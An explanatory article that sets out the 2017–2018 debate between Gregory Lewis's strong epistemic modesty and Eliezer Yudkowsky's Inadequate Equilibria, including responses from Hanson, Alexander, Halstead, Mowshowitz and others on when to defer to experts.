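# Responses in 2017 and 2018 to the dispute between Gregory Lewis's epistemic modesty and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

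## What Lewis and Yudkowsky argued in late 2017

Epistemic modesty is the practice of letting what others believe, and how often people in one's own position turn out to be right, influence one's credence in a claim (the probability, from 0 to 1, that one gives it). Hardly anyone rejects modesty altogether. For example, someone who sees all the neighbours' bins out on a Tuesday has reason to doubt that collection day is Thursday. People disagree about how far to take modesty, including whether someone who has studied a question should give any weight to their own answer when it differs from that of the people best placed to know.

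In autumn 2017 Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky took very different positions on how much people should defer to the judgment of others. Both had readers in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar, and in the overlapping "rationalist" community, which is devoted to better reasoning. Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argued for almost complete deference. Yudkowsky, a senior research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked deference as a general habit in part of *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book about why institutions fail.

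The two works came out within three weeks of each other. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) was on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum by 29 October, the date of Claire Zabel's *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'* (2017). Lewis also posted it on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, and on his own site on 24 November. Yudkowsky released *Inadequate Equilibria* in instalments. The first two chapters were online by 3 November, when MIRI said in its *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that the rest would follow over the next two weeks. MIRI (2017) announced the complete book on 16 November. The economist Robin Hanson, who had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, responded soon after publication in *Why Be Contrarian?*, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander followed on 30 November with *Book Review* (2017). Readers argued over both works in the forums' comment threads.

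### Lewis's strong modesty

Lewis argued for strong modesty, the view that in virtually all cases people should let the credences of their epistemic peers and superiors dominate their own, and should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one peer. A person's epistemic peers on a question are those who are equally likely to be right about it, and their epistemic superiors are those who are more likely to be right.

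Lewis opens with a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares. Her children could tell her that hedge funds with far better data will be on the other side of the trade, that most amateur day traders make little money, or that the whole family thinks it a bad idea. All these replies take the outside view, judging a belief by how often people in the same situation turn out to be right. They don't address the object-level reasons, the arguments and evidence about whether Google is overpriced. Taking the inside view would mean weighing those reasons directly.

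The main argument for strong modesty is based on symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They argue until each knows every consideration the other relies on, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree except these two credences and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 0.6. If the credence a perfect reasoner would hold is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, Oliver is always off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. Someone who always sides with Adam has a squared error of 0 half the time and 0.16 the other half, which averages 0.08.

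Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows. Adam may find the leaf shapes convincing and not understand why Beatrice doesn't, but she is just as puzzled by him, and the right credence given a body of evidence cannot depend on who has that evidence. Lewis therefore concludes that they too should move to 0.6. Adam does have the reasons behind his view, which Oliver lacks, but Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already reflects those reasons, so raising 0.6 because of the leaves would count them twice.

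Lewis concedes in a note that splitting the difference is only an approximation. He borrows a counterexample from the software developer Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. Each learns about one coin, sees heads, and reports a probability of 1/2. The average is 1/2, yet both people can now be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0. Lewis expects a more exact rule to still give an answer close to the midpoint in ordinary disagreements.

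The case for pooling opinions gets stronger with more people. If guesses scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ, and their errors are independent, the average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n. Ten guesses cut the error to about a third of a single person's, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This is why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar beats nearly every individual guess, and Lewis thinks credences behave in much the same way. But averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares, and if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, no crowd can get the error below half that of a single guesser. Lewis allows for this in the case of religion. Most people believe in God, but they did not reach the belief independently, and partly for that reason he puts his own credence in theism at only about 0.1.

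On most questions some people know far more than the rest of us, and in those cases Lewis no longer recommends the midpoint between opinions. Someone with a sundial who can also read an atomic clock should use the clock's time. His working rule is to find the group most plausibly expert on the question, believe what its members agree on, and hold no confident view where they are split. For example, a student may have just learned the textbook argument that a minimum wage destroys jobs. A poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether it hurts low-skilled employment, and since they all know the textbook argument, they presumably also know things the student doesn't. Months of private study do not change the student's position much, because an outsider would hardly revise their opinion of the dispute after hearing that one more amateur had taken a side. Lewis advises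 anyone with a new argument or new data to show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds.

If everyone only deferred, nobody would discover anything, so Lewis separates two credences. The impression, which he calls "credence by my lights", is a person's own assessment before adjusting for what others think. The all-things-considered credence takes the views of peers and superiors into account. (A commenter in the EA Forum thread on Lewis's essay traced the distinction to the discussion of a 2008 post by Finney.) A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while believing, all things considered, that it is probably wrong. Lewis's model is the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own view of macroeconomics but thinks he ought to implement the consensus policy if somebody made him dictator.

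Few epistemologists accept a thesis as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis responds by exempting rules about modesty from modesty itself. He admits that this is inelegant, but points out that other theories run into similar difficulties when applied to themselves.

### Yudkowsky's inadequate equilibria

Yudkowsky starts with the more practical question of when a person should expect to do something better than the rest of society. MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* presents the book as a generalisation of the idea of efficient markets, and notes that it is not about AI. A price is efficient, in the economist's sense, if you cannot predict its average movement, because anyone who could would trade on the error until it disappeared. House prices, by contrast, can be plainly too high and stay that way, because people who see the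 mistake cannot sell houses short and so have no way to profit by correcting it.

Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to hospitals, universities and governments. An inadequate equilibrium is a stable state in which a system fails to provide something many people want because no participant would gain by fixing the failure. He sorts the causes into three groups.

Yudkowsky argued that the people who make a decision sometimes do not benefit from making it well. His example was Japan's central bank, which he believed was creating too little money. He had come to this view mostly by reading economics bloggers he trusted, including Sumner. A careful friend asked how he could know this, when an ageing population or heavy regulation might equally explain the slump. Yudkowsky replied that the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew by a trillion dollars. He added that investors who saw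 the error had already marked down Japanese shares, so an outsider could neither profit from it nor correct it.

Alexander illustrates the governors' position with payoffs that he admits are made up. A boom is worth +10 to them under either policy. A collapse is worth 0 under tight money, the respectable choice, but −10 under loose money. If tight money has a 20 per cent chance of producing a boom, its expected payoff is 2, and loose money needs a chance above 60 per cent to beat that. Loose money could therefore more than double the chance of a boom and the governors would still reject it. Less than a month after the exchange with the friend, the bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3 per cent, though EA Forum readers questioned how much the episode proves.

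In other cases somebody has the answer but cannot get it to the people who need it. The book's example is babies who cannot digest food and depend on intravenous feeding. The standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil, and Yudkowsky cites a death rate of 30 per cent by the age of four. In a trial of babies whose livers the formula had already damaged, 3 of the 42 given fish oil died, compared with 12 of the 49 given soybean oil. Some specialists knew this, but parents and officials hear many alarms and cannot tell which are honest, just as a buyer cannot trust a used-car dealer's word that the car is sound. Alexander estimates roughly that of perhaps ten thousand affected families, a tenth would look for information and a tenth of those would recognise the true warning, which leaves a hundred to persuade a federal agency.

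Yudkowsky thinks the most important failures have faults in several places at once, so no single person can repair them. He imagines a field in which researchers chase citations and funders chase prestige. Every project needs both a researcher and a funder, so a study that would save many lives cheaply but bring neither citations nor prestige does not get done. If the researchers alone had the wrong aims, one altruist among them could take up the study and find a willing funder. When the funders have the wrong aims too, that altruist finds no money.

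His other main example relies on this view of research. Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a standard light box had not helped, while spending the winter in sunny Chile had. The obvious next step was to try much more light, but Yudkowsky found no published study of the idea. He did not take this as evidence against it, because he did not expect medical researchers to have tested even the first thing that came to his mind. For about $600 he hung 130 bright LED bulbs around their home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015 and partly in 2016, when she had fewer lights. He adds that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

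### Yudkowsky's case against modesty as a rule

Yudkowsky argues against modesty separately from his theory of broken institutions, which does not by itself show that modesty is a mistake. He takes the core of modesty to be an instruction to describe oneself in very general terms and ignore anything more specific. Under this instruction, a person who has studied probability theory and practised correcting known biases is allowed to think only "I use a method of reasoning that I believe is good", and must then expect the average accuracy of everyone who believes that, including cranks. Yudkowsky objects that sound reasoning uses all the available evidence, and gives dreams as an example. Most dreamers believe they are awake. If about a third of all the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, then someone who may consider only that belief should assign a probability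 of one third to being asleep right now. A reader who finds this absurd is already using more specific evidence that they are awake.

Yudkowsky also applies the rule to religion. If everyone should average their opinion with everyone else's, atheists should have a credence in God of perhaps 0.8. A modest person who refuses is trusting their own reasoning over the majority's, and Yudkowsky asks why he may not do the same about quantum mechanics. If the modest person may instead defer to eminent scientists, who are mostly atheists, then a believer may defer to priests.

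Yudkowsky thinks the outside view is useful when cases really are alike. In one experiment, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. He argues that a new company or a new scientific idea has no obvious set of precedents, so each side of an argument can pick the comparison that suits it.

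Yudkowsky accepts a theorem that seems to favour modesty. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities cannot disagree while both know that they disagree and each knows that the other knows it. Tyler Cowen and Hanson later reached similar conclusions under weaker assumptions. Hanson calls people meta-rational if they aim at accuracy and understand what disagreement implies about their own reliability. Yudkowsky thinks few people are meta-rational enough for the theorem to apply to his disagreements with them. One exception is his colleague Anna Salamon, who advised him to improvise a lesson on sunk costs instead of scripting it. He heard her out but overruled her, and spent two months on a script that failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

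Yudkowsky advises people to spend most of their thinking on object-level reasons and less than half on how reliable they and others are, to record how their judgements turn out, and to adjust. He doubts that modesty has produced notable results for anyone, and suspects that it appeals to people partly because they are anxious about status. He also warns readers not to assume that everything is broken. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, he says that a sloppy thinker will find inadequacy every time they look for it.

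### How far the two positions conflict

Lewis and Yudkowsky both defer to market prices. Lewis would stop his mother from shorting Google, and Yudkowsky writes that neither he nor his reader can predict a 5 per cent move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months. Yudkowsky defers because there are rewards for correcting a price, so he defers less where those rewards are missing. Lewis thinks weak incentives are a reason to trust experts less, but that a dissenter still has to show that he or she is better than the experts.

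Elsewhere the two are often arguing about different things. Lewis makes a definite claim about how much weight one's own opinion deserves. Yudkowsky applies the word "modesty" to what he calls "a fairly diverse set of positions": Finney's proposal to follow the average opinion of humanity on most issues, a start-up founder's reluctance to predict what customers will want, and the self-doubt of capable people who are afraid to try anything unusual. A LessWrong commenter who had encouraged Lewis to post there worried that readers would think Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty. Another commenter complained to Yudkowsky that he had confused modesty with following the majority.

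Several of Yudkowsky's arguments do not apply to Lewis's position. The argument from religion works against counting everyone's opinion equally, but Lewis gives more weight to reliable people and corrects for beliefs people took from one another. Lewis also accepts that founders and scientists should build their own theories, and he wants them to form impressions and defend them in public. But he denies that someone who knows what the experts think may conclude that the experts are wrong just because they still find their own reasons better. Yudkowsky thinks a careful person sometimes may, as he did about the Bank of Japan.

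## Hanson and Alexander on how readers could know they are the better judges

Hanson called Yudkowsky's writing on broken institutions excellent and hoped many people would read it, and Alexander credited him with useful tools for explaining why bad situations last. Both found his case against modesty much less impressive. They thought he had left out what readers most need, a way to find out whether they really are better judges than the people they disagree with. Neither reviewer mentions Lewis, although MIRI's December 2017 newsletter listed all three under recent discussion of modesty and inadequacy.

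### Three kinds of success

In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson lists three things Yudkowsky tells readers they can hope for. At most twice in a lifetime, they may add substantially to what civilisation knows, if they put in years of work. About once a year, they may combine the ideas of existing dissenters into something that works better for them than the best standard advice. And they may often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, if they can follow the arguments and have strong clues about whom to trust. Hanson thinks few people would dispute the claim about rare advances. Most of the book is about the yearly personal improvements, but readers have to choose between experts far more often.

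Broken institutions explain the yearly improvement well, because experts put much of their effort into impressing and helping one another. Hanson gives road signs as an everyday example. Officials often placate residents who want less through-traffic, so a driver with a map or GPS can sometimes find a better exit than the one on the sign. He also thinks doctors too often recommend treatment when doing nothing would be better, and investment advisers too often recommend active trading over funds that track the market.

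But reasonable people could all agree that the sign is misleading and that the driver should use the GPS, so the theory of broken institutions doesn't explain why disagreements persist. Nor does it help an outsider judge which of two quarrelling experts is right. Hanson therefore calls the work two books, a larger one on institutions, which he highly recommends, and a smaller one on disagreement, which he thinks largely fails. He suspects that only a "mood affiliation" connects them, meaning a shared attitude without a shared argument.

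In *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, a LessWrong reader answered both reviewers. The reader thought Hanson had missed how the book's chapters on institutions connect to its later advice about one's own judgement. In the reader's view, those chapters teach people when to trust the experts in a particular field, and the later advice depends on that knowledge.

This works only to the extent that incentives explain where experts go wrong, and two reviewers had doubts about that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote that in about two-thirds of his struggles with bureaucracies, the problem was one person who could have fixed things without making anyone worse off and chose not to. One of his commenters replied that an official who gains nothing by helping already has a reason to do nothing. Alexander, a psychiatrist,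 told his commenters that he still couldn't see what had stopped researchers from testing brighter lights for winter depression, since they regularly publish studies of unusually high drug doses. Even where incentives do explain the errors, a reader who understands them knows mainly that a field's advice is unreliable, and still has to decide which dissenter to believe.

### The evidence Hanson wanted

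Choosing well between experts takes meta-rationality, and Yudkowsky believes he can see signs of it in himself. He has studied Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a credence in light of new evidence, and has trained himself to abandon bad plans even after putting effort into them. Hanson accepts that these might be real signs, but objects that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that people who have them judge disputes more reliably, or that the effect is large enough to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky defends. The experts may also have advantages that Yudkowsky lacks, such as experience in the field.

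Hanson adds that a reader who takes sides has to be more meta-rational than the experts in the dispute, not just the general public. In an essay that accompanied the book, Yudkowsky noted that around 10 per cent of undergraduates don't show a given bias in laboratory tests, and he thought that with practice he could be as free of overconfidence as they are. He may well be right, but he needs to compare himself with the experts. A commenter on Alexander's review argued similarly that if only 15 per cent of people ever think about a question, someone in the top tenth of the population should still move towards the average opinion of those who do. If they are the ablest 15 per cent, two-thirds of them are also in the top tenth.

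The economist Arnold Kling's *Essay backup* unintentionally shows why Hanson wanted data. Kling once told a doctor that the tests the doctor had ordered made no sense under Bayes's theorem. He had them anyway, found them painful and unnecessary, and now urges readers who know the theorem to challenge doctors who don't. He also doubts the standard advice to put newborns to sleep on their backs, though he grants that sudden infant deaths fell after doctors began giving it and that he may be wrong. Paediatricians still give that advice. Kling knew Bayes's theorem equally well in both cases, so his knowledge of it does little to help readers decide which objection to trust.

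Yudkowsky argues, plausibly, that identifying the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than contributing something original to a healthy field. When a commenter, Jacob Lagerros, raised this with Aaronson, Aaronson agreed and compared it to the conjecture in computer science that P does not equal NP, according to which some problems have answers that are quick to check but hard to find. A reader who could never have devised a proof may still be able to follow one. But experts can check each other's arguments too, and if they still disagree after years of doing so, checking is probably not easy in that case.

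Hanson also tried to guess what Yudkowsky thinks sets him apart. One guess was that experts deny their institutions are broken and most people hesitate to contradict them, so a cynic who doesn't mind offending important people will be right more often. This would justify siding with low-status experts against high-status ones, but Yudkowsky often does the reverse. He also expects to do well where he has to work through institutions himself. He says MIRI can do better than academia, and finds it conceivable that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation he helped found, could noticeably speed up the world's innovation if it had twenty times the budget and several years to experiment.

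Hanson guesses that Yudkowsky sees himself and his associates as only moderately cleverer than other people but much more sincere, wanting the truth while most of their opponents play for status. Hanson calls this "a familiar story from a great many sides in a great many disputes", and most of the people who tell it must be wrong. His guess may not be quite fair in MIRI's case, because Yudkowsky's explanation there is about incentives. Yudkowsky describes MIRI as a small institute that sustains itself on individual donations, and says its founders deliberately organised it to avoid bad incentives.

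Hanson concedes that people who are trying hard to make a big advance may do best to assume that they are unusually meta-rational, at least within that project. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a researcher has a one in ten chance of being an exceptional judge, and that her project has a 20 per cent chance of success if she is and a 0.1 per cent chance if she isn't. About 96 per cent of her total chance of success then comes from the case in which she is exceptional, so she should plan for that case, even though her credence that she is exceptional is still only one in ten. Lewis allows a researcher much the same freedom by distinguishing the impression that guides her work from her all-things-considered credence. Hanson would confine the assumption of unusual meta-rationality to topics close to the project, though he wonders whether people can keep their thinking that separate.

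For everyone else, Hanson left the question open and hoped to return to it. In a later post, *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, he wrote that following specific expert data and theory is the most accurate approach on average, even when most experts don't follow them. He ranked going along with prestigious opinion second, ahead of dissent for its own sake. That ranking is closer to Yudkowsky's position than Hanson's review was, since a person has to judge the data and theory to know that the experts are ignoring them.

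### Alexander's regress

Alexander was more worried about how anyone could justify trusting their own judgement. In *Book Review* he starts with cases where the outside view clearly helps. His father used to go to sales presentations for time-shares, which give the buyer the use of a holiday property for part of each year, and he always came out convinced that he should buy one. When the family reminded him that everybody who bought a time-share regretted it, he replied that the salespeople had explained there were no hidden problems. The family then reminded him that time-share salespeople are very convincing liars. In the end he still found the presentation persuasive, but he accepted that he was a typical member of its audience and didn't buy.

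The same reasoning goes wrong with evolution. Alexander believes in evolution and says that about half of Americans believe in creation, so whoever is right, half the people in the debate are wrong. This suggests he should give evolution a credence of 0.5. He would like to answer that his side has the best biologists and the most educated people, but a creationist can answer that the other side has the best preachers and the people who know Genesis best. Both now belong to the group that thinks its own side is better qualified to judge, and half of that group is wrong too. The same objection applies to any further reason for trusting one's own side, so the argument can continue indefinitely.

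Alexander thinks it is sometimes right to dismiss this argument, as with evolution, but that people also dismiss it when they shouldn't. He imagines two psychiatric patients who each believe they are Jesus. One says the archangel Gabriel told him so, and dismisses the other's vision of a dove because anyone can hallucinate a dove. The other replies that hearing voices is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Alexander has met a milder version in politics, among people who agree that most voters have a distorted picture of the world but exempt themselves because they get their facts from the news site Vox.

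Yudkowsky's solution is to treat reasoning about one's own reasoning like any other reasoning. A person uses their existing skills to assess their own reliability, then to check that assessment, and defers to someone else when there is strong, specific evidence that the other person judges better. He adds in a note that nothing new happens in practice after the third level. Alexander found this vague and called the chapter the biggest disappointment of the book. Yudkowsky's advice to stop works well for people whose judgement is already sound, but the patient who saw the dove could follow it too.

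In a review with the same title as the book, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2017) also thinks Yudkowsky goes too far in arguing against the outside view. He responds to Yudkowsky's point that new situations have no clear precedents by quoting the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that unusually accurate forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique. Tetlock advises balancing the inside and outside views. McCluskey favors Tetlock's view partly because he is "pretty sure" that Tetlock knows more about this than Yudkowsky does, which is the kind of reasoning epistemic modesty recommends.

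### Status and avoided losses

After arguing that modesty is mistaken, Yudkowsky tries to explain its appeal by two emotions. One is an excessive fear of failing in public. His example is someone he once advised, who liked physics but was training to be a nurse because nursing felt certain. The other, which he calls status regulation, is resentment of people who claim more status than others think they have earned. A put-down that protects the social order has to be hard to escape, or anybody could talk their way into higher status. Yudkowsky thinks this is why "a crank would say that too" appeals to people, since no answer seems to satisfy the person saying it.

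Alexander replied with the example of John, who has never taken a mathematics class but says he has proved that P equals NP. People who doubt John are using a rule of thumb that is usually right, not protecting the privileges of professors. Alexander suggests that when modest people go wrong, they may be applying such a rule in the wrong place. He later told a commenter that the example was deliberately unfair, because Yudkowsky dislikes mathematical cranks as much as anyone. It still shows that status can't be the whole explanation. McCluskey recognized the fear of failure from his own life and suggested further causes for it. For example, people get less blame for sticking with the default choice, and they often judge their lives by how many decisions they got right when they should add up the value those decisions produced.

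Yudkowsky also says he would start to take modesty very seriously if he saw a sound formal theory behind it and saw its advocates outperform other people. Alexander calls these "very artificial goalposts", because modesty is supposed to stop people from hurting themselves, and nobody becomes famous for not buying a time-share. He compares Yudkowsky to someone who writes an investment book telling everyone to buy lots of stock, points to Warren Buffett, and asks readers to name one person who became a billionaire by not buying any.

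Kling describes the trade-off as one between type I errors, challenging the orthodox view when it is right, and type II errors, failing to challenge it when it is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks intelligent people worry too much about type I errors and so commit too many type II errors. Testing this would require counting both. If a successful challenge gains G and a failed one loses L, a challenge with probability p of being right is worth making when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p is greater than L/(G + L). If a success gains nine times what a failure loses, a 10 per cent chance is enough to break even.

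By this standard, someone much more modest than Yudkowsky could have hung the light bulbs, which cost less than sending his wife to Chile for another winter. A time-share costs a lot and gains the buyer little, so the same person should refuse it even after a persuasive presentation. Some of Yudkowsky's best examples therefore support trying cheap things, which a person can do without believing they know better than the experts.

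Alexander's kinder interpretation is that Yudkowsky was writing for unusually rational people. Yudkowsky says this himself, and promises to withdraw the claim if more than 30 per cent of the world's population reads the book. Alexander thinks the assumption is probably true, but compares the book to one that tells readers they are great at investing and comes in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. One commenter wanted a chapter on how to tell whether you are Buffett. Alexander replied that he did not really doubt Yudkowsky's ability or his readers'. His concern was how Yudkowsky could know he was good enough to write the chapter, and how readers could know they should believe him.

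### Whether deluded people give the rest of us grounds for doubt

Yudkowsky has long answered this kind of worry by saying that a person who is awake can tell, even though a dreamer may be unaware of dreaming. Likewise, a person can work out that they aren't a rock, even though a rock can't work out that it is one. He also argues that it makes no sense to reject good advice about how to think because a crank might misuse it, since a cunning enough crank can misuse any such advice.

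Hanson grants that some people may correctly recognise signs of their own good judgement. But he points out that people with poor judgement missed signs of it that they could have noticed, even though the disagreement should have prompted them to look. Someone who feels sure in an argument therefore has to ask whether they have missed something too, a question a dreamer usually can't ask.

Whether deluded people give anyone else grounds for doubt depends on how common they are and how closely their evidence resembles one's own. Suppose that 100 people disagree with the experts and ten of them are better judges. All ten feel sure of it, and so do 45 of the other 90. Someone who knows only that they feel sure has a 10 in 55 chance, or about 18 per cent, of being one of the ten. If nobody else felt sure, the chance would be 100 per cent, so the 45 mistaken people give the ten a reason for doubt.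 Now suppose that eight of the ten have a good record of past predictions, and only five of the 45 do. Someone who feels sure and has such a record has an 8 in 13 chance, or about 62 per cent, of being one of the ten.

Yudkowsky is therefore right about waking life, where he has plenty of evidence that dreamers lack. He is also right that the mere possibility of a crank saying the same thing proves nothing. Alexander compares his worry to the possibility that he is a brain in a vat, which would think exactly what he thinks for the same reasons. He doesn't believe he is one, and no observation could settle the matter. Hanson's version is harder to dismiss, because overconfidence is common and people can often find out whether they are overconfident.

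The LessWrong reader who had defended the book in *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria* thought Yudkowsky had already answered this: people should make bets and adjust their trust in themselves in each field according to the results. "This is how you figure out if you're Jesus". This is the best reply to the regress, because the result of a bet doesn't depend on the bettor's opinion of their own judgement. Betting works well for predicting whether a start-up will fail, but it helps much less with disputes that nobody will settle for decades, and skill at predicting start-ups may not carry over to them.

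The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected most of Hanson's demand for evidence in *You Have the Right to Think* (2017), which he wrote partly as a reply to Hanson. The post is a long list of rights, including the right to disagree with experts even when they are unanimous. In the LessWrong thread, he argued that nobody asks experts to prove that being better at thinking makes one better at thinking, so he saw no reason to ask Yudkowsky to prove it. He allowed that the size of the effect was a fair question. He also denied that a person must be more meta-rational than the experts to have an opinion. He thought it was enough to have some evidence or analysis that the experts hadn't already taken fully into account.

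Bayes's rule supports Mowshowitz on this last point. If the experts' view implies odds of 9 to 1 against a claim, and a person has independent evidence that is three times likelier if the claim is true, the odds become 3 to 1 against. The person's credence rises from 10 to 25 per cent. They now think the claim is likelier than the experts do, but still think the experts are probably right. If the experts had been evenly split, the same evidence would have raised the person's credence to 75 per cent, which is enough to pick a side. But the person has to estimate that factor of three and judge whether the experts really lacked the evidence. Overconfident people get both wrong, so Hanson's question still applies.

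Mowshowitz's list also includes the right to disagree with someone who has superior meta-rationality and knows all one's facts and reasoning. In *The Right to Be Wrong*, Sarah Constantin (2017) answered that anyone who did so would be more likely to be mistaken. She thought he was conflating several meanings of "should". People shouldn't have to fear punishment for their opinions, and nobody discovers anything without risking mistakes, but neither point makes a dissenter's belief more likely to be true. In a later post, *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Mowshowitz complained that advocates of modesty often defend the mild claim that other people's opinions are evidence, then act as if they had shown that nobody may weigh their own view more heavily than other people's. Lewis had openly argued for the stronger claim.

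## The forum threads on who counts as a peer and which credence to report

Several readers who argued with Lewis on the EA Forum and LessWrong accepted his rule about peers but doubted that people can often apply it. One LessWrong commenter was willing to give a peer's opinion equal weight after verifying that it was honest and independent, but thought people can rarely verify this.

### Whether a mistake can disqualify a peer

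An EA Forum commenter whom other readers called John and JH, almost certainly the researcher John Halstead, pointed out that Lewis had combined the rule that peers' credences count equally with the claim that people have peers and can reliably tell who they are. A group that believed it had no peers or superiors could accept the rule and still ignore everybody else.

*Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, starts with a strict definition of a peer as someone who matches you exactly in intelligence, rationality and information and reasons from the same assumptions. Few people will ever meet such a person. The post's writer discovered after finishing it that Lewis had just made very similar points. Lewis's definition is looser, but applying it requires an estimate of how likely each person is to be right. Halstead thought this estimate should take into account the arguments they give on the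 question itself.

Halstead's example came from the philosophy of vagueness, which deals with statements like "this is a heap of sand" when the pile is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. Supervaluationists say such a statement is true only if it is true wherever one reasonably draws the line. "It is a heap or it isn't" passes that test, but neither half passes by itself, so they accept that an either-or statement can be true when neither half is. Halstead found this extremely implausible. Many cleverer philosophers who had read more about vagueness accepted it, but he believed he could explain where they went wrong, and concluded that they weren't his peers on this question.

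Lewis replied that Halstead should instead lose confidence in his own reasons. He compared demoting people to what a crank does when he is sure there are no more real numbers than whole numbers and infers from mathematicians' disagreement that they are fools. Lewis thought that if supervaluationism were the consensus among specialists, Halstead should accept it even though it seemed false to him.

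Halstead then brought up truths that nobody should doubt, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. Suppose an equally intelligent person has thought about this just as long and denies it. Lewis would let that mistake count against her on the next moral question, so Halstead asked why it couldn't count against her on this one. Lewis answered that when a truth is obvious, many other people accept it too, and their agreement is part of the evidence against her.

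A small calculation supports Lewis's answer. Suppose two people each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, make their mistakes independently, and disagree about one question. Their answers cancel out, so the credence stays where the other evidence had put it. If that was 50 per cent, each is equally likely to be wrong. If everyone else's agreement had already put the claim at 99 per cent, the person who denies it is 99 per cent likely to be wrong. Both results are the same whichever of the two does the calculation. Lewis thought that on contentious questions, a disagreement is such weak evidence about who is the worse judge that people do better to ignore it.

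But people usually know more about a peer than the peer's answer. Another commenter, Michael, imagined asking the two people in Lewis's oak-tree example for their reasons. Beatrice might be a tree expert who has left her glasses at home, and Adam might have decided that every fifth tree he sees must be an oak. Lewis agreed that an outsider could learn this way that the two weren't peers. But if the outsider then formed his own view of the tree, that view would be just one more opinion to weigh with theirs.

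Halstead returned to the question in a longer EA Forum post, written after the COVID pandemic began and with comments from Lewis. He imagined Geoff and Hilda, who seem equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. Epistemic modesty allows someone to trust Geoff's judgment less because he has used homeopathic arguments about other medicines. Halstead saw no reason to ignore that kind of argument when Geoff makes it about sleeping pills.

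Someone might object that this gives Halstead's opinion extra weight merely because it is his. He replied, following the philosopher David Enoch, that he demotes Geoff because the argument is bad, not because he believes it is bad. If he turned out to be wrong about homeopathy, he would agree that he shouldn't have demoted Geoff. But a mercantilist, who thinks a country gets rich by exporting more than it imports, could say the same about trade economists. Halstead blames the mercantilist's poor reasoning and says this doesn't discredit the principle. That may be correct, but it doesn't help the mercantilist, who thinks his reasoning is fine.

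One reader pointed out that even a modest person can demote Geoff, since medical experts reject homeopathy. Halstead's principle matters more where no such consensus exists. He thought almost everyone should ignore nutritional epidemiology, which looks for links between diet and disease across populations, and saw a reasonable case for giving almost no weight to continental philosophers on hard philosophical questions. In both cases he trusted his own judgement of a whole field over that of the people in it. His example of the charity evaluator GiveWell was easier to defend, because GiveWell filters out studies with weak methods and then gives a lot of weight to what the remaining ones find.

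The researcher Carl Shulman took a position between the two. He thought that ranking people on a question takes a lot of information, and that getting it often means studying the question itself. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the parts of reality that physicists' equations describe but nobody observes are as real as the part we see. Physicists disagree about it, but Shulman found that they know one another's arguments and don't claim to have secret ones. Some rival interpretations turned out to be many-worlds under another name, and others left open whether the unobserved parts are real, so physicists disagreed less than he had first thought.

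Shulman also noted that people who believed in things nobody had yet seen, such as planets around other stars, often proved right. This is a reason to favour the physicists who argue in a similar way, but only someone who has learned enough about the dispute can tell which ones do. Lewis could accept this more easily than Halstead's proposal, because the track record comes from other questions and so can't simply reflect one's opinion on this one. But using the track record takes far more work than finding the relevant experts and adopting their view, and an amateur could still misjudge which past cases are similar.

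### Moving towards sceptical AI researchers

Halstead's other example was the risk from advanced AI, which many effective altruists took more seriously than most AI researchers did. He had found many of the researchers' arguments very weak, and they had hardly changed his credence. Modesty seemed to require him to move further towards the researchers than their arguments warranted. Lewis didn't see this as a drawback. He admitted it was tricky to say who was an expert on AI risk, but thought people generally do better by siding with experts than with non-experts.

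Another commenter doubted that the gap was large, citing a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The commenter thought that researchers and effective altruists assigned similar probabilities, but that researchers were more inclined to disregard anything below about 10 per cent. Someone else asked whether there were any data on effective altruists' beliefs, since the survey covered only researchers. This person had expected effective altruists to put the chance of explosive progress after human-level AI above 10 per cent.

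Someone who follows epistemic modesty has to change their credence whenever expert opinion changes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Someone who deferred to these surveys would have brought their forecast forward by 13 years without examining any arguments about AI.

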